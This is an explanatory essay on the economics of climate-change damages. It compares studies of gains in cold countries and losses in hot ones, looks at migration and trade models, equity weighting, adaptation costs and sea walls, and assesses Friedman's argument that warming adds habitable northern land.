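A study that finds a 3% gain for Finland would therefore typically find a loss of about 12% for Nigeria. If Nigerian income grew by 2% a year for 75 years, reaching 4.4 times its present level, its estimated loss would shrink by about 2.8 percentage points. That would close only part of the gap, because most of Finland's advantage comes from its climate.

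Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% range is roughly 2 to 6.7 points for ten times the income, and 2.1 to 5.7 points for 10°C of extra heat. These ranges leave out errors that the studies share, because the regression uses other economists' estimates rather than observed losses. If many of those economists assumed that poor countries adapt badly, the regression would reproduce that assumption as if it were a finding.

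### The size of the gains

Russia, Canada and the Nordic countries gain in most studies that find any winners. Three estimates for RCP8.5, the very high emissions scenario, show how heavily the size of their gains depends on the method.

| Estimate | Gains | Losses | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues (income in 2100) | Over 200% in Russia and the Nordic countries | Over 90% in India, Pakistan and Nigeria | −23% |
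| Henderson and colleagues (income in 2100) | 88% in Finland, 54% in Russia | 32% in Paraguay, 31% in Zimbabwe | −3.7% |
| Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg (welfare over all future years) | 11% in the far north of Russia | 20% in central and southern Africa | −6% |

Dell and colleagues found a clear effect of temperature only in poor countries, which suggests a fourth answer, that cold, rich countries neither gain nor lose much.

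The second row comes from Henderson, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure*, who inferred the value of a climate from where people live. Within any country, people tend to settle where it is easier to live and produce. Henderson and colleagues used population density in about 237,000 grid squares to estimate how much rainfall, heat, crop suitability and other features add to the quality of land. They compared places only within the same country, so differences in national history and institutions could not distort the result. They then substituted the climate projected for 2071–2100 and converted the change in land quality into income:

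income relative to baseline = (future land quality / present land quality)^(1/3).

The exponent of one third comes from assuming that natural resources and capital each contribute 25% of output, since 0.25 / (1 − 0.25) = 1/3. Doubling the quality of a country's land raises income by 26%, and halving it lowers income by 21%.

By this formula, an 88% gain means Finland's land becomes six to seven times as good. Henderson and colleagues concede that 25% is probably too high a share of output to attribute to natural resources in wealthy countries, which depend less on their land. If the share were 10% in Finland, the same improvement would raise its income by only about 30%.

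Whether a country is projected to gain or lose can depend on the assumptions used. In Bolivia, many people live in the mountains, which warming makes more favourable. Henderson and colleagues project a loss of 16% for the country if the measured features of the land fully determine where people should live, but a gain of 20% if today's population centres have lasting advantages that the data miss. The second assumption greatly reduces the projected gains of Canada, Norway and Iceland, because the land that improves most there is nearly empty.

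Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg acknowledge that their model leaves out thawing permafrost, wildfires, coastal damage and the spread of disease-carrying animals. All of these could harm cold regions, so the model may also overstate northern gains.

### Gains that never stop growing

Burke and colleagues' gains are so large because, on their 13°C curve, a cold country that warms up grows faster every year from then on. Suppose Finland warms from 2°C to 7°C and stays there. The curve adds

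1.27 × (7 − 2) − 0.049 × (7² − 2²) = 4.1 percentage points

to its annual growth. If Finland would otherwise grow by 2% a year, its income reaches about 50 times the baseline after 100 years and more than 2,500 times the baseline after 200.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they extended the curve to 2300 in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. Projected gains in Mongolia, Iceland and Finland reached thousands of times baseline GDP. No country can lose more than 100% of its income, so a few cold countries' gains eventually outweigh the losses of all the hot ones. Finland now produces about 0.3% of world output. If it kept that share in the baseline, a 2,500-fold gain would make its economy more than seven times as large as the whole world's baseline economy.

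The curve gives a loss of 23% in 2100, but someone who extended it over centuries could conclude that warming will make the world enormously richer. That would be very weak support for Friedman's claim about the long run, because the gain comes from compounding a growth effect far beyond anything in the data.

Modellers deal with this by capping the gains. Rennels and colleagues let no country gain more than 500% of its baseline GDP in any year, and they cite earlier work by Gazzotti and colleagues that used a cap of 100%. If countries with 5% of baseline world output all reach the cap, they add 25% to world output under the looser cap and 5% under the tighter one. Nobody has measured where such a limit lies, so the estimate of world output depends partly on the modeller's choice of cap. It would be better to drop the permanent growth effect, which the evidence on past growth does not support.

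### When people and firms move north

If warming improves some places and harms others, people can limit their losses by moving. In *On the spatial economic impact of global warming*, Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) note that 10% of the world's land produced 91% of its output in 2005. They argue that losing some land therefore need not do much economic harm, and that any large loss must come from obstacles to relocating people and production.

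One model covers the Northern Hemisphere and has two industries, farming and manufacturing. As the planet warms, the best latitudes for both shift north, and workers and firms follow. Firms innovate as they produce, and their technology gradually spreads to nearby places, which makes the new centres even more productive. When everyone can move freely, warming changes average welfare by about 1% or less.

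Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg then modeled a closed border at the 45th parallel, roughly the latitude of Minneapolis, with 6 billion people to the south and 1 billion to the north. They also varied how strongly emissions warm the planet.

| Strength of warming | Free movement, everyone | Closed border, north | Closed border, south | Closed border, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | +1.0% | +4.4% | 0.0% | +0.7% |
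| Twice the main case | +1.1% | +7.9% | −1.4% | 0.0% |
| Three times the main case | 0.0% | +8.7% | −5.1% | −2.9% |

Northerners gain when the border is closed because their land improves and no newcomers arrive to compete for their jobs. In the middle row of the table, six out of seven people lose, but average welfare is unchanged.

The south's losses depend on the discount factor. The table uses 0.95, which makes each year count 5% less than the one before. With a factor of 0.98, the south gains in all three rows, though by less than the north. The model holds population constant and leaves out rising seas, extreme weather and the buildings people would have to abandon, so it is better evidence about the value of moving than about the total cost of warming.

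Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg built a more detailed model of the whole world, divided into squares of one degree of latitude and longitude. In the coldest squares, 1°C of local warming raises productivity by about 7%, while in the hottest it lowers productivity by about 17%. Warming also changes how pleasant each place is to live in. People can migrate and trade at a cost, and firms invest more in places with larger markets. The migration costs are based on actual population shifts between 2000 and 2005, and they are substantial.

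The 6% average loss in the earlier table assumes about 5°C of warming by 2100. In a second scenario with 2.9°C of warming, close to where current policies lead, the average loss is 1% and the largest regional gains and losses are about 4% each. Henderson and colleagues doubt that the underlying data, from four dates spaced five years apart, can show how places adapt to a new climate over the long run.

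Under very high emissions, raising migration costs by 25% everywhere increases the average loss in 2200 by about a third. More people stay in crowded, poor regions such as central Africa and India, where wages fall, and fewer move north to develop the regions there. Raising only the cost of leaving Africa hurts both Africa and the rest of the world if temperatures and world population stay on their original paths. When Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg let temperatures respond, the smaller economy emits less, and the benefit of lower emissions outweighs the harm for a while.

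Conte, Desmet and colleagues (2020), in *Local Sectoral Specialization in a Warming World*, treat farming separately from other industries. In their model, the main centres of farming shift from Brazil, central Africa and India's Ganges Valley to northern Canada, Central Asia and parts of China. Hot regions turn to other industries and import more food, but their productivity in those industries is low, so people leave. By 2200, world GDP is 6% lower than it would be without climate change, and welfare is 15% lower.

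Cheaper trade helps people stay where they are, since they can buy food they no longer grow. LISER's *Trade to adapt* (2025), a summary of this research by Desmet, explains that this can make the world poorer on average over the next two centuries, because more people remain in places with low productivity. Someone who moves from a poor country to a rich one would usually earn more even without warming. If warming pushes people to move, part of the resulting rise in income comes from migration itself, and open borders could have produced that part without warming.

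Existing migration also suggests that the free-movement results are too optimistic. As Henderson and colleagues note, the income gap between rich and poor countries is already large, yet few people move from poor countries to rich ones. Rich countries would not open their borders just because the gap grew by a further 10% or 15%.

### Counting dollars, people or need

World totals usually weight each country by its GDP, so a loss of 1% in the United States counts for far more than a loss of 1% in Nigeria, although Nigeria has about two-thirds as many people. In Tol's results for 2.5°C of warming, most countries lose more than the 1.7% world average, because a few rich countries produce most of the world's output.

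The estimated effect of warming on world output can depend on which year's GDP shares are used to weight countries. Under RCP8.5, Henderson and colleagues find that warming raises world output by 3.6% if each country keeps its 2010 share of world GDP. With the shares projected for 2100, it lowers output by 2.3% to 5.3%, depending on the economic growth scenario. The estimated percentage effect on each country is almost the same in both calculations. The total changes sign because hot countries produce a larger share of world output in the 2100 projections.

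Similarly, the average quality of the world's land rises by 5% in the same scenario, but the average quality of the land where people now live falls by 14%. In countries with below-median GDP per person, 84% of people live in places where the land gets worse, compared with 55% in the other countries. The poorer countries' populations are also projected to grow much faster, so by 2100 an even larger share of people will live in the countries that lose most.

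Whether warming makes the world richer can depend on whether each country's percentage change in income is weighted by its total income or by its population. In a hypothetical world of two countries, the rich one has 100 people with incomes of $50,000, and warming raises each income by 2%, or $1,000. The poor one has 400 people with incomes of $2,000, and warming lowers each income by 10%, or $200. The rich gain $100,000 in total and the poor lose $80,000, so world income rises by $20,000 even though four out of five people are worse off.

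Equity weights correct for the fact that a dollar matters more to a poor person. Economists commonly assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to

1 / (income)^η,

where η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, a dollar is worth 25 times as much to someone with $2,000 as to someone with $50,000, and the loss of $80,000 counts as $2 million.

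| What is counted | Result of warming |
|---|---|
| Dollars (η = 0) | Gain of $20,000, or 0.3% |
| People (average percentage change in income) | Loss of 7.6% |
| Need, with η = 1 | Loss equivalent to $1.9 million for the rich |
| Need, with η = 1.5 | Loss equivalent to $9.9 million for the rich |

In this example, the total turns negative once η exceeds about 0.07, which represents only a slight concern for the poor. The exact value of η would matter more if the income gap were smaller or the gain for the rich were larger.

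Rennels and colleagues use an η of 1, taken from a survey of experts, and also test 1.5, the value in recent work by Barrage and Nordhaus. The Rennels formula applies η to average consumption in each year, so it gives less weight to a dollar in a richer future than to a dollar today. But it ignores inequality between countries, because it treats a Finn and a Nigerian alive in the same year as if they had the same income.

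Critics of equity weights object that governments don't use them in other policies. A rich country that believed a dollar did 25 times as much good abroad would give far more foreign aid than any country does. Governments do behave this way, but their reluctance to give aid doesn't reduce the harm that a $200 loss does to someone who lives on $2,000.

### Whether the winners could pay the losers

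Economists who prefer to count dollars answer the problem of inequality with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. In the example, each rich person could pay $800 of the $1,000 gained. The resulting $80,000 would cover every poor person's $200 loss, and each rich person would still be $200 better off. On this view, governments should aim for the largest total and deal with its distribution separately.

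Nobody has to end up worse off when total income rises, but the poor in the example recover their losses only if the rich pay them, and such payments are rare even within a single country. In 2022, for instance, the US Congress let the main programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports lapse. No international authority can tax Canadian or Russian gains and send the money to Nigeria. Governments set up a UN fund for climate losses in developing countries in 2023 and pledged less than $1 billion in its first two years, or under 15 cents for each person in those countries.

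Compensating people for climate change is also harder than compensating them for lost jobs. Many of the losses are decades away, when today's governments will no longer be in office to keep their promises, and no payment can compensate someone who has died in a heatwave. Henderson and colleagues add that most of the emissions that harm poor countries come from economic activity elsewhere, so the people who lose most did little to cause their losses.

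Open borders would let some of the losers share in the gains without government transfers. In Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg's model, everyone has the same welfare when people can move freely. With a closed border, the south is worse off than the north even without warming, and warming widens the gap.

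## How far adaptation reduces the losses

People who cannot leave a place that is getting hotter can still adapt, for example by buying an air conditioner, planting a different crop or voting for a sea wall. How much this reduces their losses depends on who has to pay and how long it takes.

### Who pays and what causes delay

Households and firms pay for many adjustments themselves and keep most of the benefit, so they have a reason to act without waiting for a government. Kahn (2023) argues that, as time passes, free markets therefore reduce the economic damage from a given amount of warming. But people often lack credit or don't know what would help. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024) add in *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?* that poor American households often use less air conditioning on hot days because it costs too much to run, and that crop insurance can weaken farmers' reasons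 to prepare for heat.

Governments usually pay for sea walls, drainage and warning systems, because these also protect people who contributed nothing. Planning and budgeting cause long delays, and many governments act only after a disaster. The US government paid for most of New Orleans's new flood defences, which cost about $14.5 billion, after Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people in 2005.

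Higher income also protects people, through sturdier houses, better hospitals and roads that ambulances can use. Nobody has to pay for this protection as adaptation, but it comes only as fast as the economy grows. Kahn compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Giuseppe Formetta and Luc Feyen found in 2019 that, between the 1980s and 2007–2016, the worldwide death rate among people exposed to weather disasters fell by a factor of 6.5 and the share of exposed wealth destroyed fell by a factor of nearly five.

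Disaster deaths can fall for reasons other than rising income. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. Cyclone Sidr, which was at least as strong, killed fewer than 5,000 there in 2007, when the country was still very poor but had warning systems and shelters.

### The cost of protecting the food supply

Most studies of adaptation cover one crop or one cause of death. *Growth and adaptation to climate change in the long run* (Dietz and Lanz, 2025) instead estimates how much the whole world economy has adapted since 1960 and what it gave up to do so.

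Their growth model divides the economy into farming and everything else. In simplified form,

farm output = technology × inputs × exp(−Ω × extra greenhouse gas in the air).

The inputs are land, labour, capital and energy, and Ω sets how strongly climate change harms crops. Dietz and Lanz chose Ω using 571 results from crop models. They left out studies in which farmers adapt, to avoid counting adaptation twice.

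When yields fall in the model, food becomes more expensive. People can't easily replace food with other goods, so labour, capital and research move into farming. Families also have slightly fewer children. Dietz and Lanz chose 11 further parameters so that the model would reproduce actual population, output, productivity, cropland and energy use from 1960 to 2015. They then reran the model with climate damage set to zero. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of climate change.

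| Loss of output in 2020 | Before adaptation (range) | After adaptation (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9.6% (gain of 1.8% to loss of 26.6%) | 3.9% (gain of 0.6% to loss of 10.4%) |
| Rest of the economy | 0.5% (0% to 1%) | 5.3% (gain of 0.9% to loss of 13.4%) |

Adaptation removed about 60% of the farming loss but made the loss in the rest of the economy ten times as large. Because farming is only about 5% of world output, the total loss of output rose from about 1% to about 5%. Adapting can still be worthwhile in the model, because a shortage of food hurts people more than a shortage of other things.

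Some of that loss reflects a smaller population, which was 2.2% lower in 2020 than it would have been without climate change. Output per person was about 1.7% lower in farming and 3.2% lower in the rest of the economy.

By 2020, climate change had raised farming's share of the world's capital by 0.3 percentage points and the share of labour in farm research by 2.4 points. By then, most of that extra labour came from time people would otherwise have spent raising children. In 1970, much more of it came from research in other industries, and output is still lower because of the innovations lost in those decades.

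The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. An extra 2.4% of the world's labour force would be more than 80 million people, but the world has only about 9 million full-time researchers in all fields. Dietz and Lanz define research broadly to include other work to improve products, but the number is still hard to believe. They also assume that everyone foresees the future perfectly and that workers and capital can change industries at no cost, which makes adaptation look easier than it is. On the other hand, the model doesn't let farmers switch crops or move production to cooler regions.

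Dietz and Lanz put the total harm between 1960 and 2020 at 5.5% of consumption, ranging from a gain of 0.9% to a loss of 15.3%. Their central estimate conflicts with Tol's view that past climate change was mostly a net benefit. Much of the disagreement is about crops. Tol counts a large gain from CO2 fertilisation, while the crop models behind Dietz and Lanz's estimate include that gain and still show lower yields overall.

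If nobody restricts emissions, the model projects that climate change will reduce farm output in 2100 by 25% without adaptation and 5% with it. Emissions on this path are close to those in RCP8.5, so both losses should be smaller under current policies. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) projects that adaptation and higher incomes will offset only about a third of losses in crop yields by 2100 under high emissions.

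### Whether heat does less harm than it used to

If people are adapting, an extra degree should do less damage now than it did fifty years ago. Burke and colleagues tested this for 21 outcomes, including crop yields, deaths, crime and economic output. For each decade, they estimated how much each outcome changed with 1°C of warming, or with a fixed amount of rain or wind. These estimates capture the effect of everything people did, whether or not they did it because of the climate.

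The harm from a given change in climate fell significantly for six of the 21 outcomes and rose for five. For the other ten, the data could not show whether it had changed. American incomes became 20–30% less sensitive to temperature, while maize and soybean yields in Brazil became about twice as sensitive. The effect of tropical cyclones on economic growth showed no decline.

Progress in adapting to heat can also stop. Barreca, Clay and colleagues, in *Adapting to Climate Change*, found that an extremely hot day caused about 80% fewer deaths in the United States in 1960–2004 than in 1900–1959. Burke and colleagues found that the effect of such days on deaths has since risen to only slightly below its level in the 1970s and 1980s.

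Greater sensitivity to weather doesn't always mean that adaptation has failed. American farmers who plant maize more densely harvest more on average but lose more in a drought. Better medicine can increase heat's share of deaths by reducing deaths from other causes.

#### A test that misses adaptation

Another common method compares the effect of one hot year with the effect of a temperature change that lasts for decades. If the lasting change does less harm per degree, economists attribute the difference to adaptation. Several well-known studies found little difference. Ghanem, Pretis and Schuurman (2026), in *To what extent can long-differencing capture climate adaptation?*, show that this comparison tends to understate adaptation, because neither measurement cleanly separates weather from climate.

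Suppose one hot year cuts yields by 10% per degree, but lasting warming cuts them by only 4% because farmers adapt, so the true effect of adaptation is 6 percentage points. If the short-run estimate puts 90% of its weight on the one-year response and 10% on the lasting response, it will be 9.4%. If the long-run estimate puts 40% on the one-year response and 60% on the lasting response, it will be 6.4%. Subtracting one estimate from the other then gives an adaptation effect of 3 points, half the true one. In simulations with American temperature data, Ghanem and colleagues found that this method missed 30–80% of adaptation. The method would also understate the difference if lasting warming did more damage per degree than one hot year, and it doesn't measure the cost of adaptation.

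*The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) uses this kind of comparison and still reports substantial adaptation in most regions, so the true amount in those regions may be larger. Burke and colleagues compared decades instead, so the criticism does not explain their results.

#### Better outcomes despite greater sensitivity

Burgess, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *The economics of climate adaptation optimism*, object that this research overlooks how much outcomes have improved. In *Economic development is key to addressing climate change*, Burgess notes that Brazilian cereal yields have more than tripled in 50 years, even if their sensitivity to heat has risen. The preprint divides a trend into three parts:

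change in outcome = (sensitivity to climate × warming) + (sensitivity to income × growth) + everything else.

Burgess finds that the second part is often at least ten times as large as the first.

Crop yields can rise even as they become more sensitive to warming. Suppose a field once yielded 1 tonne and lost 5% of that for each degree of warming, and now yields 3 tonnes and loses 10%. After one degree of warming, the farmer still harvests 2.7 tonnes, far more than before, but the loss has grown from 0.05 tonnes to 0.3.

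Burgess and colleagues' measure is the better guide to whether people will be poorer than today. Burke and colleagues' measure matters more for losses relative to a baseline, because the baseline already includes the growth in yields. Development reduces a relative loss only where it makes people less sensitive to the climate, as it has with deaths from disasters.

### Sea walls

Coastal protection shows how much adaptation can achieve where the technology is well understood. In a hypothetical town, a flood that causes $2 billion of damage comes once a century on average, an expected loss of $20 million a year. Half a metre of sea-level rise makes that flood ten times as frequent, which raises the expected loss to $200 million a year. A wall would cost $1 billion, or about $50 million a year in interest and upkeep. It would keep out all but a once-in-500-years flood, which would cause $3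 billion of damage because people would have built more behind the wall. The expected loss from that flood is $6 million a year, so the wall would save the town far more than it cost. A second town with the same length of coast but a tenth of the property would lose about $20 million a year without a wall, which is less than the wall would cost.

| Expected cost per year ($ million) | Rich town | Poor town |
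|---|---|---|
| Flood losses today | 20 | 2 |
| Flood losses after sea-level rise, no wall | 200 | 20 |
| Flood losses after sea-level rise, with wall | 6 | 0.6 |
| Cost of the wall | 50 | 50 |
| Total with wall | 56 | 50.6 |

The wall saves the rich town $144 million a year. In the poor town, it would cost more than the damage it would prevent, even though flood losses there are ten times what they were.

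Most of the world's coastal property is in places more like the rich town. Jochen Hinkel and colleagues estimated in 2014 that if nobody raised sea defences, floods would cost 0.3–9.3% of world GDP a year by 2100. Building and maintaining higher dikes would cost $12–71 billion a year. Bjørn Lomborg's *Welfare in the 21st century* (2020) details one high-emissions scenario. Without higher dikes, annual losses reach $55 trillion, or 5.3% of GDP. With them, floods cost $38 billion and the dikes $48 billion, together 0.008% of GDP.

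That percentage is so small partly because the scenario assumes a world about ten times as rich as today's, but $86 billion is less than 0.1% even of today's GDP. The outcome behind the 5.3% figure would almost certainly never happen, because people would build walls or leave rather than let the sea flood them year after year.

Walls also don't prevent all the harm. They can trap marshes between rising water and concrete, and salt water can still seep into wells. When Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in 2021, the rebuilt defences around New Orleans held, but LaPlace, a nearby town outside them, flooded.

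### Whether costly emission cuts do harm

If income protects people from the weather, a policy that slows growth could leave them more exposed. Burgess and colleagues argue that expensive emission cuts could do harm this way. The benefits of cutting emissions are spread across the world and over centuries, while a levee almost immediately protects the people who pay for it. Burgess points out that Louisiana could have eliminated all its emissions after Katrina and still faced nearly the same hurricane risk.

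Pielke (2026), in an article also called *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, argues that costly emissions cuts could often do more harm than good if death and damage rates from climate hazards fall by 0.5% for every 1% rise in income. On that assumption, a policy that lowers income by 2% raises those rates by about 1%. If climate hazards cost 1% of income, this adds only 0.01% of income to the damage. For economic losses, the argument therefore depends almost entirely on the direct cost of the policy. It is stronger for deaths in poor countries, where income affects nutrition and medical care as well as protection from storms.

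Pielke illustrates the danger with an answer from ChatGPT, which estimated 12–44 million extra deaths if world growth were one percentage point lower for 30 years. Emission cuts would probably slow growth by much less than that. In 2022 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 2°C would reduce annual growth by 0.04–0.09 percentage points until 2050, not counting any benefit from less warming. Those models assume well-coordinated policies. Real policies could slow growth by several times as much, but that would still be far less than one percentage point.

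The price of energy can also overstate the cost to the economy. Burgess calculates that a carbon tax of $190 per tonne would more than double the price of oil. But much of the tax revenue is not lost, because governments can return it to households or use it to cut other taxes.

The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, whom Pielke quotes, calls switching to renewables "the easier way to deal with climate change". Where solar and wind power are already cheaper than coal, replacing coal need not slow growth. Burgess and colleagues support that switch, so the dispute is about measures that remain expensive, such as making cleaner steel or closing a power plant long before it wears out.

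Delay is a more serious problem for their argument. CO2 accumulates, so people who wait for damage before cutting emissions will already have committed themselves to further damage. Burgess also acknowledges that adaptation does not reduce the chance of reaching a tipping point.

Dietz and Lanz's model includes both adaptation and the cost of cutting emissions. The best policy in the model limits warming in 2100 to 1.7°C instead of 3.2°C and raises welfare by 8%. But the policy keeps output outside farming lower than it would otherwise be until after 2075, which supports Burgess and colleagues' point that people alive today would bear much of the cost. The welfare gain also depends heavily on how much warming harms crops. If the harm is as small as the most optimistic crop studies suggest, the gain almost disappears and the best policy no longer includes a tax on emissions.

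### Limits to adaptation

Adaptation is easiest when people can copy a solution that already works elsewhere. After the deadly heatwave of 2003, France greatly reduced deaths on hot days, but only to the level that Burke and colleagues found in the rest of Europe. Tol notes that the hottest cities have no hotter city to copy. Money may not solve this, since *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* finds that in rich regions averaging above 27°C, lasting warming does more harm than a single hot year would suggest. Outdoor workers also face a physical limit, because sweat cannot cool them once the air is hot and humid enough.

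Poor countries also lack the money for solutions that already exist. UNEP estimated in 2025 that developing countries would need $310–365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2023 they received $26 billion in public money from abroad.

The speed of warming matters because buildings, roads and irrigation systems last for decades. If buildings last 50 years, their owners replace 2% of them each year and can design the new ones for a warmer climate at little extra cost. At the recent rate of 0.27°C per decade, one degree of warming takes 37 years, enough time to replace about three quarters of the buildings. At 0.7°C per decade, the rate that would bring warming to 3°C by 2050, one degree would take 14 years, enough time to replace only 28%. Owners would have to refit many of the rest or abandon them early.

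### Two errors in damage estimates

Some studies assume that people will not adapt at all. They usually hold the response to temperature measured in the past fixed until 2100, or keep sea defences at their present height while the water rises. In the example of the rich town, this error raises the estimated annual cost from $56 million to $200 million.

Other studies treat adaptation as free. They let the harm shrink as people become richer or more used to heat, but leave out the cost of the air conditioners or walls that make this possible. For the rich town, that would give $6 million. Heutel, Miller and Molitor (2021) projected deaths among older Americans under three assumptions, one of which lets each region adapt to its future climate. Allowing for adaptation greatly reduces the projected deaths, but a count of deaths leaves out the cost of protection. Carleton and colleagues avoided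 both errors by adding spending on adaptation to the value of the remaining deaths. Readers can check whether a study that claims a large benefit from adaptation includes this cost. However, Josephson, Guerra Su and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Economics of Climate Adaptation* that many published estimates of costs and benefits deserve scepticism.

Some economists also make this assumption less openly. They measure each year's temperature against the average of the previous 20, 30 or 40 years, which implies that people adapt fully to a new climate within that time. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) describes a study of this kind in which the economy became more sensitive to temperature over the years. The study's authors acknowledged that their assumption about adaptation might not match reality.

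Kahn's own estimate, a 7% loss of world output by 2100, uses this kind of moving average. The method assumes that people adapt fully within decades, and the data, from 1960 to 2014, reflect whatever people did to protect themselves in those years. Kahn considers the figure too high because it leaves out future adaptation, but only adaptation beyond what the estimate already includes would justify a lower figure. The cost of that extra adaptation would also have to be subtracted from the losses it avoids.

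## Whether the balance turns positive over centuries

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first calculations of how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and he hoped the result would be "more equable and better climates". According to the American Institute of Physics's history of the subject, the few scientists who considered the matter over the next half-century also expected warming to be beneficial.

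Modern optimists disagree about when the benefits come. Ridley (2013), in *A response to my critics on global warming*, expects them now and for some decades yet, while Friedman expects them only in the long run. Tol's estimates, with a net benefit so far that later turns into a cost, fit Ridley's order better. But Friedman's argument does not start from such totals. It has four premises:

1. People have fitted their farms, houses and cities to the present climate, so any change is costly at first, but this cost fades over centuries.
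2. Greenhouse warming is strongest in cold places and in winter, when extra warmth is welcome.
3. Cold limits where people live more than heat does, so warming adds habitable land.
4. Extra CO2 helps most crops grow and reduces their need for water.

If the cost of change is temporary and the benefits are permanent, the balance must eventually turn positive, unless the list omits a lasting harm. Higher CO2 does help crops grow, though how much varies by crop. The other premises need more qualification.

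### Whether the cost of change fades

Friedman argues that most of what people have built for the present climate will wear out before the climate has changed much. A few degrees of warming over a century would give Minnesota roughly the present temperature of Iowa, and most farmers will switch crop varieties several times in that period for other reasons.

This works for a change that eventually stops, but while warming continues, each further degree makes more investments unsuitable. If people still emitted 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year after 2100, UNEP's rule of thumb implies another 2°C of warming per century, from 2.9°C in 2100 to 4.9°C in 2200 and 6.9°C in 2300. The long run that Friedman describes therefore begins only after people have almost stopped emitting CO2. His argument may support cutting emissions slowly, but it doesn't support continuing to emit indefinitely.

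Friedman also points out that humans have lived through larger climate swings than the one now expected, but those swings were mostly towards cold. Willeit, Ganopolski and colleagues (2019), in *Mid-Pleistocene transition in glacial cycles explained by declining CO2 and regolith removal*, simulated the past 3 million years. Their results suggest that the planet was never more than 2°C above its pre-industrial temperature during the Quaternary, the period of ice ages that began about 2.6 million years ago. Current policies would take the world past that level around 2050. Humans were also hunter-gatherers for most of their history, with no cities or farmland to abandon.

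Other optimists stress how little of a modern economy depends on the weather. Econlib (2011) quotes the economist Thomas Gale Moore, who noted that farming, forestry and fishing make up less than 2% of US GDP and that factories can operate almost anywhere. This is a good reason to expect small losses in rich countries, but it also suggests that any gains would be small, because a factory that warming cannot harm will not benefit much from it either.

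### Warming in cold places and hot ones

Friedman is right about where warming is strongest. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* shows the Arctic and Antarctica warming more than the tropics.

Climate change would still make hot places hotter. Friedman (2022), in *Land Gained and Lost*, reads the IPCC's figures as showing that 3°C of global warming would raise maximum temperatures in hot, crowded regions by about 3°C. The IPCC also projects that hot extremes over land that used to occur once a decade will occur between five and six times a decade at 2°C of warming, and more than nine times at 4°C.

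To test whether any land would become too hot to live on, Friedman looked for the hottest places where people live now. The hottest city by average temperature is Assab in Eritrea, at 30.5°C. Another 3°C could make 28 cities, with about 33 million people in total, hotter than any city is today. If the same share of the world's land became unusable, the loss would be about 1 million square kilometres. Friedman treats this as an upper limit and thinks the true figure is probably close to zero.

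This test leaves out humidity, which limits how well sweat can cool people. Scientists measure heat and humidity together with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that people could not survive long above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, and that about 7°C of global warming would make it doubtful whether people could live in some regions. In laboratory tests in 2022, Daniel Vecellio and colleagues found that even young, healthy adults began to overheat in humid air at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C.

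Moderate warming is therefore more likely to shorten the working day in hot regions than to empty them. This supports Friedman's estimate of habitable land, which measures area and so leaves out the lost work.

### How much land becomes habitable

Friedman compared a map of where people live with a map of January temperatures and found that settlement in the north ends at about −15°C. He then assumed 3°C of global warming above today's level. Northern winters would warm about three times as much, or 9°C, so land where January now averages −24°C would reach −15°C. The lines on the map for those two temperatures are about 720 km apart and run for about 15,000 km over land:

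720 km × 15,000 km = 10.8 million square kilometres.

He estimated that a 0.6-metre rise in sea level would move the coast inland by 60 metres along 356,000 km of shoreline. That would be a loss of about 21,000 square kilometres, or about one five-hundredth of the gain.

The gain is about 10% larger than the area of the United States, which is about 9.8 million square kilometres. The article mistakenly describes it as more than twice that area, but Friedman's later posts describe it as about equal. The 3°C of warming is measured from today, so it would bring the total to about 4.4°C above the pre-industrial level. For the further 1.5°C that current policies would bring by 2100, the same method gives half as much land, 5.4 million square kilometres.

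#### Whether anyone would want the land

Friedman calls the new land "barely habitable", which he takes to mean more than two people per square kilometre and in some areas fewer than ten. At densities of two to ten, 10.8 million square kilometres would hold 22 to 108 million people, or about 0.3–1.3% of the world's population. But he argues that each band of land farther south would also improve, so the combined effect is like adding the same area of fully usable land.

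That would be true if cold winters were the only thing keeping northern land empty, but Iceland suggests other things matter too. Iceland is rich, and January in Reykjavik averages about 0°C, 15 degrees above Friedman's limit, but the country has only about four people per square kilometre. Its summers are cool, much of its soil is poor and it is far from large markets.

Northern Canada and Siberia have similar problems. Ice sheets scraped the soil off much of northern Canada, and permafrost lies under most of Siberia, where the ground can sink or turn to bog as it thaws. Winters will also stay dark as the climate warms. Water should be less of a problem, since the IPCC expects precipitation to increase at high latitudes.

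In a postscript, Friedman cites two estimates of new cropland, both lower than his own estimate of habitable land. In 2011 Xiao Zhang and Ximing Cai, who took account of soil and moisture, found a net change of between −0.8 and +1.2 million square kilometres. In 2002 Navin Ramankutty and colleagues, who also allowed for plants needing less water when there is more CO2, found a gain of 6.6 million square kilometres. Friedman is not surprised by the difference, because land can be warm enough for people but unsuitable for crops, as the Sahara is. For the same reason, his own figure is a poor guide to how useful the new land would be.

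Making empty land fit for production may add little to world output, because a small share of land produces most of that output. Rossi-Hansberg uses the same fact to argue that the world economy can lose some land without losing much output.

#### Land where people already live

Most people live on land that warming would make worse. In the 2024 version of their study, Henderson and colleagues revise their estimates, projecting that RCP8.5 would raise average land quality by 10% worldwide but lower it by 11% where people now live.

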